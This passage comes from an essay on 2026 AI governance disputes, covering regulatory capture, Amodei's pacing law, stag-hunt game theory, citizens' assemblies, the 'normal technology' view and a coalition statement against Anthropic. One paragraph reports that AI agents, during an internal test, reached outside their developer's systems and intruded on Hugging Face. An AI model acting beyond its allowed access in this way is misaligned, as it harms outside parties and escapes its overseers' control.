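Gebru's larger complaint was regulatory capture. Two days after the accord, she told Goodman that the companies wanted to regulate themselves so that nobody would hold them to existing laws. She also thought the claims of existential risk were overblown. In her view, AI needs no special rules, and a company that sells a defective system should answer for the damage in court, as a maker of defective cars would.

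The accord fits her description well, since the companies run the controls, hire the auditors and face no penalty for failing. But it does not protect them from lawsuits, because a voluntary agreement between a president and six companies cannot take away anyone else's right to sue. A company might still cite its compliance as evidence that it took reasonable care.

A weakness of liability law is that it mostly works after somebody has been hurt. The prospect of paying damages should make a company careful, but only up to the amount it could pay. If agents did hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage, as Amodei fears, a small laboratory would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone. Drug makers need approval before they sell a medicine and can still face lawsuits afterwards. Gebru's remedy could work alongside a requirement for advance testing in the same way.

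Amodei's proposed law is open to a different charge of capture, that large companies want rules only they can afford to follow. Luccioni and LaCroix warn that licences, thresholds based on computing power and costly compliance could keep out smaller developers and open-source competitors, depending on their design. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which partly answers this concern because a start-up far behind the leaders would be exempt. But a company that was catching up would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious rival.

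Several of the measures would hurt Anthropic. Officials could stop its training runs, and evaluators with an employee's access would see things the company would rather keep private. The waiting period would fall hardest on the company with the best model, because a company with a weaker model has less to gain from using it. Amodei also wants federal law to be a floor, which would let states pass stricter rules. A company seeking regulatory capture would be more likely to ask Congress to override state laws.

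Other parts of the proposals look more comfortable for Anthropic. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company had to advance at the same speed, the leader would keep its lead. This kind of effect is why competition law normally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He also wants tighter export controls on China. Anthropic had earlier called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both policies may have good security reasons, but they would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. Willison noted that the company was absent from a July letter defending open-weight models, which anyone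 can download and run, although Anthropic said it had never advocated banning them.

The term "capture" therefore describes the accord well, and capture is a reasonable fear about an agreement among companies to limit how fast they all develop AI. The term fits poorly for a law that lets officials block the training runs of the company proposing it, if Congress keeps that power in the bill.

### Who should set the pace

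Even if a rule for slowing AI is fair, the people proposing it may be the wrong ones to set it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He advised taking Amodei's essay just seriously enough to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

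The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, offered an alternative in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They want a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. Organisers of such assemblies usually choose ordinary people by lot, and the members hear evidence and deliberate before they decide. The People's AI Assembly of 19 October reflects the same view that the public, not the companies, should decide.

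Landemore and Tang start from game theory. Axios had described the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. Landemore and Tang think the situation is closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and a hunter who stops trusting the others will settle for a hare.

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose two companies each get 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race, while a company that races alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If one company thinks the other will slow down with probability p, it can expect 4p from slowing down and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. It should slow down whenever p is above two-thirds, so anything that makes its rival more trustworthy helps. If a company that races alone gets 5 instead, it can expect 2 + 3p from racing, which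 is more than 4p for every possible p, so it will race however much it trusts its rival.

Whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much a lead is worth, and so on how likely it is to end in disaster. People who disagree about existential risk can therefore disagree about which game it is. Someone who thinks a runaway AI would ruin the winner along with everyone else will see a stag hunt, while an investor who thinks the danger is remote and the market is worth $30 trillion may see a prisoner's dilemma.

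If the AI race is a stag hunt, the players need assurance that the others will cooperate. Google and OpenAI employees had made a similar point in their letter about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, writing that the government's pressure worked only "if none of us know where the others stand". Embedded evaluators could supply some assurance by reporting whether a company keeps its promises. But Landemore and Tang doubt that these evaluators could reassure a rival, let alone the government in Beijing, if the company engages them and sets the thresholds they apply. They think a citizens' assembly could be a witness that everyone believes.

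An assembly would have more right than Anthropic to say how much risk people should bear, the question safety engineers want society to answer. But it would depend for its evidence on experts, many of whom have worked for the companies, and it could not force the US or Chinese government to listen. Amodei wrote that society must have a say and that a slower pace would allow time for public debate, but his plan gives the coordinating role to companies and governments.

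### A rival account: AI as normal technology

The disputes so far mostly assume that somebody needs to control the speed of AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, questioned this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Electricity was a normal technology in their sense, even though it changed almost everything, because the change took decades and people stayed in charge.

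Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improvements in AI models, the products built on them, and the slow process by which people and organisations learn to use those products. Factories got little benefit from electric motors until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are strict. They conclude that society has time to adapt and that the prospect of a sudden leap to uncontrollable superintelligence is a poor basis for policy.

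They therefore prefer making society more resilient to restricting access to models. Restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies concentrates power, and one leak defeats the policy. Resilience means assuming that bad actors will get capable models and strengthening whatever they would attack. For instance, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so email providers are better placed than AI developers to stop phishing.

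Some evidence from workplaces supports them. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a study in which programmers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster but took 19% longer, though the tools have improved much since then. The rapid progress of models in 2026, including the mathematical proofs, weakens any reassurance drawn from slow progress in AI itself, as does METR's finding that AI help is nearly doubling the pace. But the models' progress does not refute a theory about how slowly institutions change.

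The Hugging Face incident is a harder case because the agents did their damage during an internal test, before any hospital or bank had decided whether to adopt the model behind most of the activity. Slow adoption doesn't protect against a system that can reach outsiders from its developer's own computers. Yet resilience did help, because Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, largely with its own models, which is the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

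Proponents of the view that AI is a normal technology had already qualified it in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within years. The two groups agreed that a sufficiently general and capable AI, if anyone deployed it soon, would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that audits and transparency were worthwhile and that governments should watch for a secret, self-accelerating burst of AI progress. Their shared position is largely compatible with Amodei's risk assessments and evaluators, but much less so with rules that hold back the most capable models.

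### New alliances

By November, critics who disagreed about almost everything else were attacking Anthropic. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

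The Center for AI Safety was behind the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction, which Amodei had signed. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center described itself as joining "a rare coalition", but six days later it said in its newsletter that it had led the effort. The more than 1,000 signatories were an unusual mix. They included Nate Soares, who believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development as "Beff Jezos". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also picked out Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face. Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on AI ethics, signed too.

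Like critical researchers, the signatories dislike the use of safety as a brand, but many dislike it for the opposite reason. Gebru thinks the companies exaggerate the danger, while Soares thinks Anthropic understates it by continuing to build. A coalition like this can damage a company's reputation, but it is unlikely to agree on a law, since Verdon and Soares would want opposite things from one. A few signatories also run their own AI businesses.

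In a second essay twelve days later, Amodei defended Anthropic's approach as a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company that behaves responsibly pushes others to copy it. He said that when recruits joined because of a particular safety practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and that those companies then took more interest in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, though the evidence is Amodei's own recollection. He admitted that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. He rejected a complete halt because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

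David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Gebru had used the same words two months earlier, but she wanted courts to hold the companies to existing law, while Sacks was speaking for an administration that had told them to police themselves. If politicians reject Amodei's plan as capture and put nothing in its place, the companies will be left with the self-regulation Gebru had criticized.

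Luccioni and LaCroix criticize the companies' opponents. They argue that "AI" does not refer to one clear thing, since people use the term for chatbots, surveillance cameras, data centres and imaginary future machines. In their view, protesters who treat all of these as one menace reinforce the companies' story of a single, powerful and autonomous force. They compare this to a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for public alarm that exaggerates a threat and fixes it on a scapegoat. Politicians and newspapers usually direct such panics at a group with little power, but Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the AI industry's own leaders are helping to spread this one.

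Their example from climate policy shows how companies benefit from the vagueness of the term "AI". Jensen Huang of Nvidia has defended the growth in fossil fuel use by saying that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". But the programs that do most for climate science are mainly small predictive models, while large language models account for most of the new demand for data centres. Because both are called "AI", companies can use the benefits of the small models to excuse the pollution from the large ones.

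Luccioni and LaCroix do not measure whether protest helps the companies, for example by tracking investment or public opinion after a demonstration. They also go too far in claiming that any policy meant to govern "AI" must fail if the word does not refer to a unified class of technologies. Food law covers products as different as oysters and breakfast cereal by setting different rules for different hazards, and the EU's AI Act similarly sets different rules for different uses of AI.

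Their advice to be specific has better support. Vandals who wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, made at best a confused choice of target. People who opposed actual data centres over electricity, water and pollution did much better. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand are among the places that have temporarily halted construction. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports a CNBC count showing that American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. Those votes may slow AI development more than a 14-day wait would, and they didn't require voters to take a position on superintelligence.
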